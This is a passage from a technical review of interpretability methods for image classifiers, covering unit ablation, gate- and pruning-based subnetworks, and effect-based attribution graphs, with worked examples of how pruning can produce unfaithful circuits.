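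These results show that a network can learn to classify images well with units that are much less selective. They don't show that a network which already has a waterfall unit can classify waterfalls just as well without it, and Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet could not. Selectivity may also matter more at some stages of training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity was important for learning in the first few passes through the training data.

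### What follows for a node in a class graph

A channel's place in a class attribution graph is therefore only weak evidence that the class depends on it, and a small effect from ablating the channel is only weak evidence that the class doesn't.

A unit's responses help predict which class loses the most accuracy when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes in Places. They trained it on units from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on units from two others. It named the correct class for 38% of the units, which is far better than guessing. Some of its errors were probably close, since a unit that detects beds can matter more to "youth hostel" than to "bedroom".

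The most active units may not be the most selective. Meyes and colleagues mapped all the units in their clothing classifier and coloured the map in three ways: by activation on a picture of trousers, by selectivity for trousers, and by how much ablating each unit harmed recognition of trousers. The three versions highlighted different groups of units. This evidence is only suggestive, because they compared the maps by eye and measured activation on only one picture. They also note that a unit whose removal harms recognition may simply lie on an important path through the network.

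The size of a network's weights doesn't reliably show which units matter either. Zhou and colleagues found that removing units with larger total weights tended to do more damage. But Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, found a much weaker match for individual weights. At most about 25% of the largest tenth of weights were also in the tenth whose removal affected accuracy most, compared with 10% expected by chance.

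None of these experiments chose units by Summit's counts, so they don't test its graphs directly. The ablation test suggested earlier for the hand channels in the tench graph should remove those channels one at a time and also all together, in case some are redundant. It should also ablate the same number of other channels with similar activations, because removing strong signals may do damage whatever they represent. A reliable test would need more photographs of tench than the 50 in ImageNet's validation set, where each additional error would lower accuracy on the class by 2 percentage points.

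### Newer models and transformers

Newer studies often remove groups of units, and several have found that the damage is concentrated in particular classes. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, studied networks that learn without class labels by matching altered versions of the same photograph. They identified units that respond selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, removed each group and measured which ImageNet classes were most affected.

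ImageNet has no class for faces, but removing the face units hurt performance on several dog breeds, as well as on "seat belt" and "cradle", whose photographs often contain people. Removing the word units hurt performance on "padlock", "wallet" and "dust jacket", but also on insects, which would be hard to guess from the units' label. Prince and colleagues used one set of photographs to find the most affected classes and another to measure the damage, so that classes that did badly by chance in the first set would not inflate the result.

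*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in the image-processing part of a model called Topo-Omni. The paper concludes that the model needs these units to recognise faces. Activating face-selective units also made the model more likely to report a face, whatever the image showed. But Topo-Omni is a topographic model, designed so that units with similar responses lie close together, and ordinary models may not separate functions between units as clearly.

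Removing class-specific units can also improve accuracy. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), removing them from an audio model lowered accuracy on angry and happy speech but raised it on country and pop music. Removing random neurons did not change accuracy on the music, so the neurons for country and pop influence the answer. The model may have been relying on them too much.

Dipani and Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, found category-selective units in all the trained models they examined. Their lesion tests showed that these units were neither necessary nor sufficient to predict activity in the matching regions of the human brain. The tests did not measure classification, so the models might still need these units to recognise the categories.

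Vision transformers show evidence of both redundancy and specialisation. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) tested InstructBLIP, a language model that accepts images. Its image descriptions broke down only after the researchers disabled 8–26% of the neurons in its vision transformer, but disabling 0.33–1.63% was enough in the module that passes visual information to the language model. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) removed selected groups of connected units from vision transformers, which reduced accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 for equally many random units.

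Other parts of a network may also compensate for a missing one. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that when researchers ablate an attention head in a language model, later components can partly make up for the loss. The measured effect then reflects both what the head did and how the rest of the model changed in response. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found similar compensation in an image model built partly from transformer layers. It compared ablations of whole blocks, rather than single units, with random changes of the same size, and found that the compensation depended on what the missing block had computed.

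If a feature is spread over many units, researchers can remove its direction (the combination of activations that represents it) from all of them at once. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends this for language models. In its experiments, ablating a single unit that distinguished grammatical words such as "the" from content words barely changed the model's predictions, which the paper attributes to redundancy.

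None of these studies repeats Zhou and colleagues' full experiment on a standard vision transformer, which would mean removing each unit in turn and measuring the accuracy of every class. The effects might well be smaller than in AlexNet, given how many neurons InstructBLIP's vision transformer could lose. If so, researchers would also have to remove groups of units or whole directions to find out whether the individual units were unimportant or had substitutes.

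## Subnetworks found by pruning and learned gates

Pruning and learned gates can be used to remove as many units as possible while keeping the network's answer the same, whereas ablation removes a few units and measures the effect. The remaining units form a subnetwork that is sufficient for the answer. They are candidates for the nodes of an attribution graph because the search should discard any unit that isn't needed to produce the answer. However, a network can often produce the same answer in several ways, and the search may find one that the full network doesn't use.

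### Gates learned for one photograph

AEVis looked for subnetworks of this kind, which it called datapaths. In the same year, Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, put a gate on every channel of a trained network. A gate is a number that multiplies the channel's whole activation map. A gate of 1 leaves the channel unchanged, a gate of 0 switches it off, and a gate above 1 amplifies it. The network's weights stay fixed. For each photograph, the method looks for the gates that minimise

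$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i \;+\; \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k|, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the full network and the gated network give to class $i$, and $\lambda_k$ is the gate of channel $k$. The first term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the two networks give every class the same probability. The second term penalises open gates, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. Gates can't be negative because a negative gate would reverse the sign of its channel's activations. The photograph's correct label doesn't appear in the formula, so if the full network classifies a tench as a salmon, the first term favours gates that reproduce that error.

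Wang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.05, so closing a gate from 1 to 0 lowers the $\gamma$ term of the loss by 0.05. Suppose there are only two classes, and the full network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If closing a gate changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the cross-entropy rises by 0.037, which is less than 0.05, so the total loss falls. If closing it changes them to 0.7 and 0.3, the cross-entropy rises by 0.116, so the gate should stay open.

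The search starts with every gate at 1 and adjusts all of them together in 30 small steps, keeping each gate between 0 and 10. Among the settings that preserve the network's top answer, it selects the one with the lowest gate total. The channels whose gates remain above zero form the photograph's critical data routing path.

Wang and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 with the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. A path contained 13.5% of the channels on average, or about 540 of roughly 4,000. The top answer stayed the same by design. The path's top five answers included the correct label for 88.5% of photographs, compared with 90.0% for the full network.

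For comparison, they removed the least active channels, 2% at a time, until the top answer changed, which left 89% of the channels. The comparison favours the gates, which can amplify the remaining channels and don't have to stop at the first change of answer. Still, it suggests that activation is a poor guide to which channels can be removed without changing the answer.

They also switched off critical channels in the full network. Switching off only the 1% with the largest gates, about five channels per photograph, lowered top-1 accuracy by 33.8%. Switching off all of them brought it close to zero. This shows that these channels matter in the full network, not only in the reduced one. The evidence would be stronger if they had also switched off the same number of highly active channels outside the path for comparison.

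### How the paths cluster

Photographs can be grouped by the similarity of their gate values. In VGG-16, these groups matched the ImageNet classes increasingly well in later layers. Paths also differed within a class. For "tench", Wang and colleagues found one cluster of fish seen from the side, one of squatting anglers holding their catch, and one of difficult photographs, including an image turned on its side. Summit, by contrast, makes a single graph from all the photographs in a class.

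Crowd workers compared groupings for 100 classes. They judged the gate-based clusters more consistent than clusters based on late-layer activations in 52% of cases and less consistent in 22%, and saw no difference in the other 26%.

When an attack made the network misclassify a photograph, the path stayed close to the original in early layers and came to resemble the target class's paths in later layers. The shift was clear when the network mistook a tabby cat for a car wheel, but hard to see when the target was "tiger cat", because the paths of the two cat classes already overlap.

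### Subnetworks for whole classes

Like a datapath, a path for one photograph may leave out channels that matter for others of its class. Wang, Hu and Su (2019), in *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, therefore learned one set of gates per class. They turned the class score into a number $p$ between 0 and 1 for the full network and $q$ for the subnetwork, and minimised

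$$-\,p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

averaged over many photographs, plus a penalty on open gates. Half of the photographs showed the class and half showed other classes. This balance matters, because otherwise a subnetwork that gave every photograph a high score would do well.

They applied the method to AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with a sparsity limit of 0.5, which presumably means that at most half of the gates could stay open. They describe the subnetworks' performance as comparable to the full network's, but don't report their final sizes or accuracies. Similar classes tended to have similar subnetworks. One cluster included French loaf, cheeseburger and hot dog. Another included airliner, lighthouse and boathouse, which may have been grouped more because of the open sky and water in their images than because of the objects.

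Heat maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a class score, also located the object more accurately in 16 of 18 combinations of network and method when the class's subnetwork replaced the full network. But a map that fits the object better isn't necessarily a better explanation. If the full network uses the water to recognise a fireboat, a map that marks only the boat omits evidence the network used.

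Lin, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, trained a second network to predict a pathway for each image from the classifier's activations. The pathways consist of individual positions in the activation maps rather than whole channels. On CIFAR-10, using the pathways lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 77.5% to 77.1% and VGG-11's from 92.6% to 92.1%. Pathways for images of the same class also overlapped more than those from Wang and colleagues' gates (40% versus 22% in VGG-11). Some of this overlap may come from the second network, which takes input from the classifier's last layers and could learn a standard pathway for each class.

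The ImageNet accuracies are higher still, at 99.2% for AlexNet's pathways and 99.7% for VGG-11's. However, the classifiers were trained and tested on the same images, the ImageNet validation set shrunk to 32 pixels. They had largely memorised these images, so the figures are weak evidence of accuracy on new photographs.

Lin and colleagues transferred pathways between images by combining the neurons that appeared often enough in a class's pathways and applying the result to other images of that class. AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 77.5% with the full network to 100% with these combined pathways. They suggest that the pathways remove noisy neurons. A simpler explanation is that they gave each image the pathway of its own class, so a dog pathway that labeled every image "dog" would still classify every dog correctly. Testing the dog pathway on images of cats would distinguish between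 these explanations.

### Pruning connections instead of channels

Gates on channels don't show which connections between the remaining channels matter. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, instead pruned kernels, the slices of a filter that each take input from one earlier channel. Kernels correspond to edges in Summit's graphs. The target was the activation of a chosen channel rather than a class score. They estimated each kernel's effect on the target by multiplying the kernel's output by the gradient, then kept the highest-scoring kernels without retraining or rescaling anything.

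One channel in AlexNet's third convolutional layer had 12,864 kernels leading to it. A subnetwork of 13 of them produced activations highly correlated with the channel's original ones, and was small enough to draw in full. Other channels needed many more kernels. The method can also find separate subnetworks for different groups of images. Hamblin and colleagues extracted one for terriers and one for metal objects from a polysemantic channel that responds to both.

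Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, extended this work to all 1,000 class outputs of AlexNet. Their score, circuit substitution accuracy, measures how well a subnetwork preserves the function of a class output. The median class needed 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned network's score. The overlap between two classes' subnetworks ranged from less than 1% to more than 99%.

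This 5.0% is not directly comparable to the 13.5% of channels in a routing path, because a path that keeps 13.5% of the channels in each of two neighbouring layers keeps only about 1.8% of the connections between them. The path also has to work for only one photograph.

Moderate pruning raised the score, which peaked at 188% of its unpruned value with a median of 13.3% of connections left. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between pathways, and that pruning removes some of the interference. This may be right, but a subnetwork that does much better than the full network no longer reproduces its behavior. If the aim is to explain the full network's decisions, including its mistakes, the improvement counts against the subnetwork.

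### The same score from different units

Inhibition also causes a more serious problem, because removing a unit removes its negative signals, some of which may have kept later units at zero. A unit that was inactive on a photograph can then become active and produce the answer in place of the units that originally did.

Consider a made-up network with four units and a photograph of a sheepdog on a lawn, with no sheep in it. The first layer has a fur unit with an activation of 4 and a grass unit with an activation of 2. The second layer has a dog-head unit and a sheep unit:

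$$\text{dog head} = \text{ReLU}(\text{fur}), \qquad \text{sheep} = \text{ReLU}(2\times\text{grass} - 2\times\text{fur})$$

The score for "sheepdog" is the sum of the activations of the dog head and sheep units. In the full network, fur lowers the sheep unit's input to 2 × 2 − 2 × 4 = −4, which ReLU replaces with zero, so the whole score comes from the dog head unit. If only grass and sheep remain, fur no longer lowers the input, and the sheep unit's activation is 2 × 2 = 4.

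| | Fur | Grass | Dog head | Sheep | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Only fur and dog head | 4 | removed | 4 | removed | 4 |
| Only grass and sheep | removed | 2 | removed | 4 | 4 |

Both subnetworks have two units and reproduce the score exactly, so a search based only on size and output can't distinguish them. But only the first carries the signal that produced the score in the full network. A graph drawn from the second would suggest that the network used sheep to recognise the sheepdog, although there are no sheep in the photograph.

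Another photograph could reveal the mistake. If the same dog is indoors, fur is 4 and grass is 0. The full network and the first subnetwork still give a score of 4, while the second subnetwork gives 0. A subnetwork fitted to many varied photographs is therefore less likely to be wrong than one fitted to a single photograph. It can still fail if nearly all the photographs share the same background.

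### Pruning that picks irrelevant units

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that this can happen in real networks. They wrote the aim of pruning as

$$\min_{m}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\Phi(x),\,\Phi(x;\,m\odot a)\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \|m\|_0 \le \kappa$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the full network's output for image $x$, $a$ contains the units' activations, and $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that keeps or removes each unit. $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two outputs, and $\kappa$ is the number of units allowed to remain. Nothing in this formula requires the remaining units to have been active in the full network.

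To exploit this gap, they built a greedy procedure that deliberately looks for irrelevant units. It estimates the effect of removing unit $j$ as

$$s_j = \left|\,a_j\,\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial a_j}\right|$$

and removes the unit with the smallest estimated effect, then recalculates the estimates and repeats. An ordinary version would remove inactive units first because their estimate is zero. Khakzar and colleagues' version exempts units with an estimate of zero and removes the least important of the others.

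In the sheepdog example, the fur and dog head units each have an estimate of 4. The sheep and grass units have estimates of 0, sheep because it is inactive and grass because it feeds only the sheep unit. The procedure therefore has to start with fur or dog head. If it removes fur, the dog head unit drops to 0, the sheep unit rises to 4, and the score stays the same.

Khakzar and colleagues ran the procedure on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When it kept 10% of the units, about 69% of the kept units had been inactive in the full network. They call such a pathway an artificial construct because it doesn't reflect how the network originally encoded the image.

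They designed this procedure to fail, so it shows only that the pruning objective allows bad solutions. The learned gates are a fairer test, since Wang and colleagues were trying to find important channels. When the gates started at 1, as in the original method, about 8% of the selected units were originally inactive. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the pathways overlapped much less with the originally active units.

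The starting values probably matter because random gates weaken some suppressing signals before the search begins, which can immediately activate units that were inactive in the original network. If all gates start at 1, the original activations are intact at first, so an inactive unit has no effect on the output and only the penalty changes its gate. With Wang and colleagues' settings, the penalty alone takes 29 of the 30 steps to close a gate. If other gates close far enough in the meantime to activate the unit, the search may keep it.

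Khakzar and colleagues also generated images that strongly activated the output with only the selected 2% of units operating. For a photograph of figs, the greedy pathway and the one from random starting gates produced images that looked like noise. Gates that started at 1 did better, which may explain why Wang and colleagues found paths that made sense. So the objection applies much more strongly to pruning as a general principle than to Wang and colleagues' results.

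### Selecting units by contribution

To fix this, Khakzar and colleagues dropped the requirement to preserve the output and selected the units that contributed most to it in the full network. Their simpler method calculates the greedy procedure's estimate $s_j$ only once, before removing any units, and keeps the units with the highest values. In the sheepdog example, this selects fur and dog head.

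Their second method, based on integrated gradients, averages the gradient while the activation rises from zero to its actual value:

$$c_j = a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \Phi(\alpha a_j;\,x)}{\partial a_j}\, d\alpha$$

Integrating the gradient can correct errors of the simpler estimate. In the earlier pooling example with the values 5 and 4.9, the simpler estimate gave the 5 a contribution of 5 instead of 0.1. If only this activation rises from zero, its gradient is 0 until it passes 4.9 and 1 afterwards, so the integral is the correct 0.1. But Khakzar and colleagues also state that a layer's contributions add up to the effect of removing the whole layer, which generally requires all its activations to rise together. The 5 is then always the larger value and again gets a contribution of 5, so redundant units can remain a problem.

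Both methods give inactive units a contribution of zero, so the selected pathways exclude these units by definition. This exclusion isn't evidence that the methods work. For evidence, Khakzar and colleagues used the pathways to mark important pixels. They held all units outside the pathway at their original activations, instead of setting them to zero, and calculated how small changes to each pixel would affect the output through the pathway.

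When Khakzar and colleagues deleted pixels in order from least to most important according to their maps, the output changed considerably less than with maps that applied the same contribution formulas directly to pixels. They also deleted the most important pixels and retrained the classifier on the altered images, using CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap, a dataset of bird photographs. Accuracy fell much more than with the pixel-based maps, and about as much as with Grad-CAM, an established heat-map method. The maps also changed when the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones, as maps should if they depend on what the network has learned.

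These results support the remedy only indirectly, because they test the pixels rather than the units. Lin and colleagues ran a more direct test on VGG-11 by removing each pathway and measuring the remaining network's accuracy. Accuracy was below 1% after they removed the pathways selected by the simpler contribution method or by gates that had started at 1. It was still 88–89% after they removed the pathways selected by gates that had started at random values.

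Yet the pathways from random starting gates were 99.9% accurate when used alone. They were sufficient for the answer, but the network hardly needed them, as Khakzar and colleagues' objection predicts. The numbers need checking, though, because they come from the classifiers that had memorised their test images. The 88–89% also barely changed whether the pathway contained 20% or 80% of the neurons, which is hard to explain.

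### From sufficiency to actual use

Preserving an output shows that a subnetwork can produce it for the tested inputs when the other units are set to zero or to their averages, but not that the full network produces it in the same way. If a subnetwork without any of the hand channels still recognised every tench, the full network would not need hands to recognise them, but it might still rely on hands whenever they are visible.

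There is also usually more than one sufficient subnetwork. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that many different subnetworks could replicate a model's behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested a language model on the same copying task with common words and with rare words. The resulting subnetworks differed but implemented the same computation. Differences between two subnetworks therefore don't always mean that the model works differently.

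The problem Khakzar and colleagues encountered also appears in more recent work on language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with most weights set to zero, then pruned them to find small subnetworks for simple tasks. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated the main results but found that some units changed roles after pruning. One unit detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original.

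Drori also pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for similar performance on the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Pruning had thus assembled a mechanism for a task the model had no reason to have learned.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned it using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a subnetwork could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the resulting subnetworks failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, while the full model was right 81% of the time. Like the grass and sheep units, these subnetworks worked only on the kind of input used to select them.

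Repeating the search can make subnetworks less dependent on the chosen inputs. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) randomly delete examples from the dataset, extract a subnetwork each time, and keep only the units that appear in nearly all of them. This guarantees that a small number of changes to the dataset won't alter the decision on those units. If each image has a 90% chance of being deleted in a run, and a unit must appear in more than 95% of runs, the guarantee covers up to five changes.

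For "African crocodile", the method kept a channel for teeth and dropped one for birds, and the subnetwork's accuracy rose to 94%. On unfamiliar kinds of images, its subnetworks were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and had up to 41% fewer units. But the network doesn't necessarily use a stable unit, just as it doesn't necessarily use a channel with a high count in Summit.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best test of whether a model actually uses these subnetworks. Zhang trained gates on a vision transformer for 100 ImageNet classes. The subnetworks had to reproduce the model's own decisions rather than the correct labels. Zhang set removed units to their average values and limited a rescaling step that would otherwise amplify the few remaining activations. The subnetworks agreed with the full model on whether an image belonged to the class about 90% of the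 time, compared with at most 68% for random subnetworks of the same size.

Zhang then removed 70% of the full model's weights, which badly damaged some classes, and restored a few percent of the weights for one class at a time. Restoring weights inside the class's own subnetwork reversed 93% of the total damage, as measured by the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number elsewhere, including in other classes' subnetworks, reversed at most 42%. For "American alligator", accuracy fell from 92% to 48% and returned to 92% when Zhang restored weights in that class's subnetwork.

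This is much stronger evidence than a preserved output, because Zhang found the subnetworks before damaging the model and then used them to predict which weights each class needed. But the evidence applies to each subnetwork as a whole, not to every unit in it. The average subnetwork contained 15% of the model's 74,160 units, or about 11,000, far too many to read as a graph.

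## Vision graphs whose edges measure effects

Summit's influence edges measure how much signal one channel passes to another, but a strong signal makes no difference if other inputs keep the receiving channel at zero. Tests of whole subnetworks can show that a group of units matters without showing which unit feeds which. Since 2022, several teams have drawn graphs of vision models in which an edge measures how much an earlier node affects a later one. Some estimate this effect by tracing scores or gradients backwards through the network, while others change the earlier node and measure the result.

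### Dividing up a class score

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a class score backwards through the network, but it mixes together everything that contributed to the score. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) separate these contributions. They choose one channel, set every other channel's share of the score in that layer to zero, and continue the backward pass.

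For example, suppose a photograph gets a score of 10 for "dog", of which 6 comes through a fur channel and 4 through an eye channel. To find what the fur channel depends on, the method ignores the 4 and divides only the 6 among the channels of the layer below. If a channel for fine lines receives 4.5 and a channel for brown receives 1.5, their edges to the fur channel have weights of 75% and 25%.

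Achtibat and colleagues applied this to a photograph that VGG-16 classified as a bee-eater, a colourful bird. One late channel responded to animals on branches. Its relevance came from earlier channels that responded to horizontal pieces of wood, knobbly brown surfaces, colourful feathers and colourful threads. Unlike Summit's edges, these edges are tied to the class score for a particular photograph.

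Achtibat and colleagues also found that the photographs that activate a channel most are not always the ones where it contributes most to the prediction, so they choose a channel's dataset examples by relevance instead of activation. But relevance is still calculated by dividing up a score according to fixed rules. In the example, the fur channel was not switched off to check that the score would fall by 6, and the actual fall could be much smaller if other channels carry the same information.

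### Gradients between layers

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, start from a few dozen example images of the same thing. They score the edge from channel $m$ to channel $n$ of the next layer by multiplying an activation by a gradient:

$$|a_m|\,\frac{\partial \lVert a_n\rVert}{\partial a_m}$$

Here $a_m$ is the activation of the earlier channel, and $\lVert a_n\rVert$ is the overall size of the later channel's activation map. The gradient gives a very active channel a low score if the next layer hardly responds to it. The method averages the scores over all images and selects a fixed number of channels in each layer. It then goes back and forth through the layers, each time keeping the channels with the strongest links to those selected in the neighbouring layers, until the selection stops changing.

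With 100 photographs of cars, the method found InceptionV1's car channel in mixed4c and the channels for wheels, windows and car bodies that feed it. Olah and colleagues had previously found these by hand from the network's weights.

For a stricter test, Rajaram and colleagues built CatFish, a dataset in which each image shows two objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, and retrained InceptionV1 to name the pair. They looked for the channels that represent each object and cut the connections between two layers of the resulting graph. To cut them, they set the object's channels in the earlier layer to zero, ran the next layer, and restored every channel there that wasn't in the graph to its original value.

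Cutting the connections for an object made the network much worse at recognising pairs that contained it and slightly better at recognising other pairs. When the researchers cut the sports-car connections and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it was about equally likely to choose any pair that included a loafer, because it could still recognise the loafer but not the car.

Rajaram and colleagues repeated the test with the same number of channels, this time choosing the most active ones in each layer. This also lowered accuracy, but by much less. The two selections had little overlap, so many of the most active channels had little effect on the output. In this direct comparison, effect-based edges were better than activation counting at identifying the channels that affect the output. However, the network had been retrained on an artificial task, and the comparison on ordinary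 car photographs didn't include the most active channels.

The main limitation, according to Rajaram and colleagues, is that the user has to fix the number of channels per layer in advance. If a class depends on three channels in one layer and thirty in another, a graph with ten in each will include seven unnecessary channels in the first and miss twenty in the second.

### Concepts as nodes

A graph of channels is hard to interpret if the channels are polysemantic or if a concept is spread over many of them. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) instead uses directions in activation space as nodes, which it finds without labels in three steps.

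First, they divide each photograph of a class into regions with similar activations. They start at the last chosen layer, where a photograph of a jay might split into bird and background, and subdivide these regions at each earlier layer.

Next, they cut out each region, set the rest of the image to zero, enlarge the cut-out and run it through the network. They average each channel's map, so each cut-out becomes a list of numbers, and group similar lists into clusters. They then remove noisy clusters and treat each remaining cluster in a layer as a concept, which becomes a node in the graph.

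Finally, they measure the edges. To find the direction of an earlier concept, they train a simple classifier to separate its cut-outs from random images and take the direction $v$ that points towards the cut-outs. They then ask whether a small step in this direction brings the later layer's activations closer to the centre $q$ of the later concept. For a cut-out $x$ that belongs to the later concept, the sensitivity is

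$$S(x) = -\,\nabla_z\,\lVert f(z)-q\rVert_2 \cdot v$$

where $z$ is the cut-out's activations in the earlier layer and $f$ stands for the layers in between. The edge's weight is the share of the later concept's cut-outs for which $S(x)$ is positive. The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but a positive value would then mean that the step increases the distance, which contradicts the paper's own explanation.

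Suppose the later concept is "wheel on the road" and has 50 cut-outs. If a step towards "wheel" brings 45 of them closer to the centre, the edge from "wheel" has a weight of 45/50, or 0.9. The weight measures how consistent the effect is, not how large. A concept that brings all 50 cut-outs very slightly closer gets a weight of 1, while one that brings 40 of them much closer gets 0.8.

To test the nodes, Kowal and colleagues took 50 ImageNet classes, picked one concept in each of four layers, and subtracted its direction from the activations. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions, but this is a weak comparison for convolutional networks. Their activations after ReLU are never negative, so the centre of any concept has no negative entries either. Subtracting it therefore weakens many channels at once, whereas subtracting a random direction probably strengthens about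 as many as it weakens. Subtracting the concepts of unrelated classes would be a better control.

They tested the edges only by correlation, without removing any to see the effect. Concepts with stronger average paths to the class also tended to have cut-outs with higher class scores. This supports the edge weights as a group, but a cut-out that shows most of a tow truck will get a high score for "tow truck" whether or not the individual edges are right.

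### What the concept graphs show

In VGG16's graph for "tow truck", the concepts of wheels and patches of asphalt feed into the concept of a wheel on the road. The last layer has one concept for tow trucks and another for the surroundings, which include roads, trees, people and the cars being towed. Both strongly influence the class. In GoogLeNet's graph for "jay", the last layer separates blue jays from other jays, although ImageNet puts them in one class.

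Kowal and colleagues also compared architectures. Graphs with four layers had many weakly connected concepts in early layers and fewer, more strongly connected ones in later layers. By the last layer, every model had about two concepts per class, typically the object and its background. In the graphs covering every layer, the number of concepts peaked at around 20, about a third of the way through the network.

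In convolutional networks, the number of connections per concept fell steadily across layers, while in transformers it stayed about the same until the last layer. The weights of the last edges also varied more in transformers. Kowal and colleagues suggest that transformers are better at distinguishing important from unimportant concepts, which might help explain their higher accuracy. But the number of concepts depends partly on the clustering, and the method creates smaller regions in earlier layers by design. Running the method on untrained networks would show how much of the pattern comes from training.

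They also used the graphs to study why a ResNet50 had classified a tricycle with a collapsible hood as a rickshaw. Most regions of the photograph were closer to concepts from the "rickshaw" graph than to those from the "tricycle" graph. The wheels and handlebars matched the tricycle concepts, while the hood and the background matched the rickshaw concepts. The hood may well have caused the error, but only removing it from the photograph would show this.

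### Switching off one unit at a time

*Granular Concept Circuits* measures edges by intervention and uses channels as nodes, or individual neurons in transformers. Kwon, Lee and Choi start from a single photograph and select each unit whose activation on it is in the top 1% of that unit's activations across the dataset. This avoids a problem with Summit's counts, because a channel that responds about equally to every photograph will rarely qualify.

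From each selected unit, they work forwards. They set the unit to zero, record how much each unit in the next layer falls, and divide by the sum of all the falls. If $a_i$ is the normal activation of unit $i$ in the next layer and $\hat a_i$ is its activation without the earlier unit, the sensitivity score is

$$S_{NS,i} = \frac{\max(0,\;a_i-\hat a_i)}{\sum_k \max(0,\;a_k-\hat a_k)}$$

If switching off a fur unit lowers a dog-head unit by 3 and a muzzle unit by 1 but raises a sheep unit by 2, their scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The graph therefore leaves out suppression, as Summit's does. Dividing by the sum also removes the absolute size of the effects, since falls of 0.03 and 0.01 would give the same scores.

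An edge also has to pass a test of semantic agreement. If $T_s$ and $T_t$ are the sets of photographs that activate the earlier and the later unit most, the semantic flow score is the share of the first set that is also in the second:

$$S_{SF} = \frac{|T_s\cap T_t|}{|T_s|}$$

If the two units each have ten top photographs and share four, the score is 0.4. The method keeps an edge if its sensitivity is unusually high and its semantic flow is at least the average for the next layer. It then repeats the procedure from the units it has just reached until it finds no more edges.

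Kwon and colleagues introduced the second score to remove connections between units with unrelated meanings, which they call spurious. This makes the graphs easier to interpret but less complete, because the score can remove real connections. If switching off one unit changes another, the connection is real regardless of what their top photographs show. For example, InceptionV1's car channel passes its signal to channels that otherwise respond mainly to dogs. Their top photographs probably have little overlap, so the score could remove this connection from the graph.

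Kwon and colleagues extracted 17 separate graphs from ResNet50 for a photograph of a scoreboard, including one each for sky, flags and clocks. To check that the selected units matter, they removed all the units in each photograph's graphs at once and measured the average class score over 100 photographs.

| Units removed | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
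| Units in the graphs | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
| Same number at random | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| Same number outside the graphs | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

Removing the units in the graphs lowered the score by 8.6 on average, compared with 2.4 for random units, so the full network relies on many of these units. However, the procedure starts from units that respond unusually strongly to the photograph, while most random units probably respond weakly. Removing equally active units from outside the graphs would show how much the edges add. Kwon and colleagues also didn't run the selected units on their own, so the test doesn't show that the graphs are enough to produce the answer.

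In a separate test on the last block of ResNet50, Kwon and colleagues removed edges in order of sensitivity, and performance fell steadily. Rajaram and colleagues' gradient-based edges did slightly better. Kwon and colleagues point out that their method aims to separate the concepts in a photograph, not to find the single graph that matters most to the class.

Separate graphs can help explain an error. ResNet50 classified a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Either switching off a graph related to soccer balls or amplifying one related to the dog raised the score for "schipperke". This is better evidence than the comparison of the tricycle and rickshaw graphs, because the researchers changed the units and saw the score change.

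*Granular Concept Circuits* compares itself with the three earlier methods. The table below adds what each method's edges measure.

| Method | Nodes | Edge | Starts from | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achtibat and colleagues | Channels | Share of relevance | One image | Not counted as a circuit |
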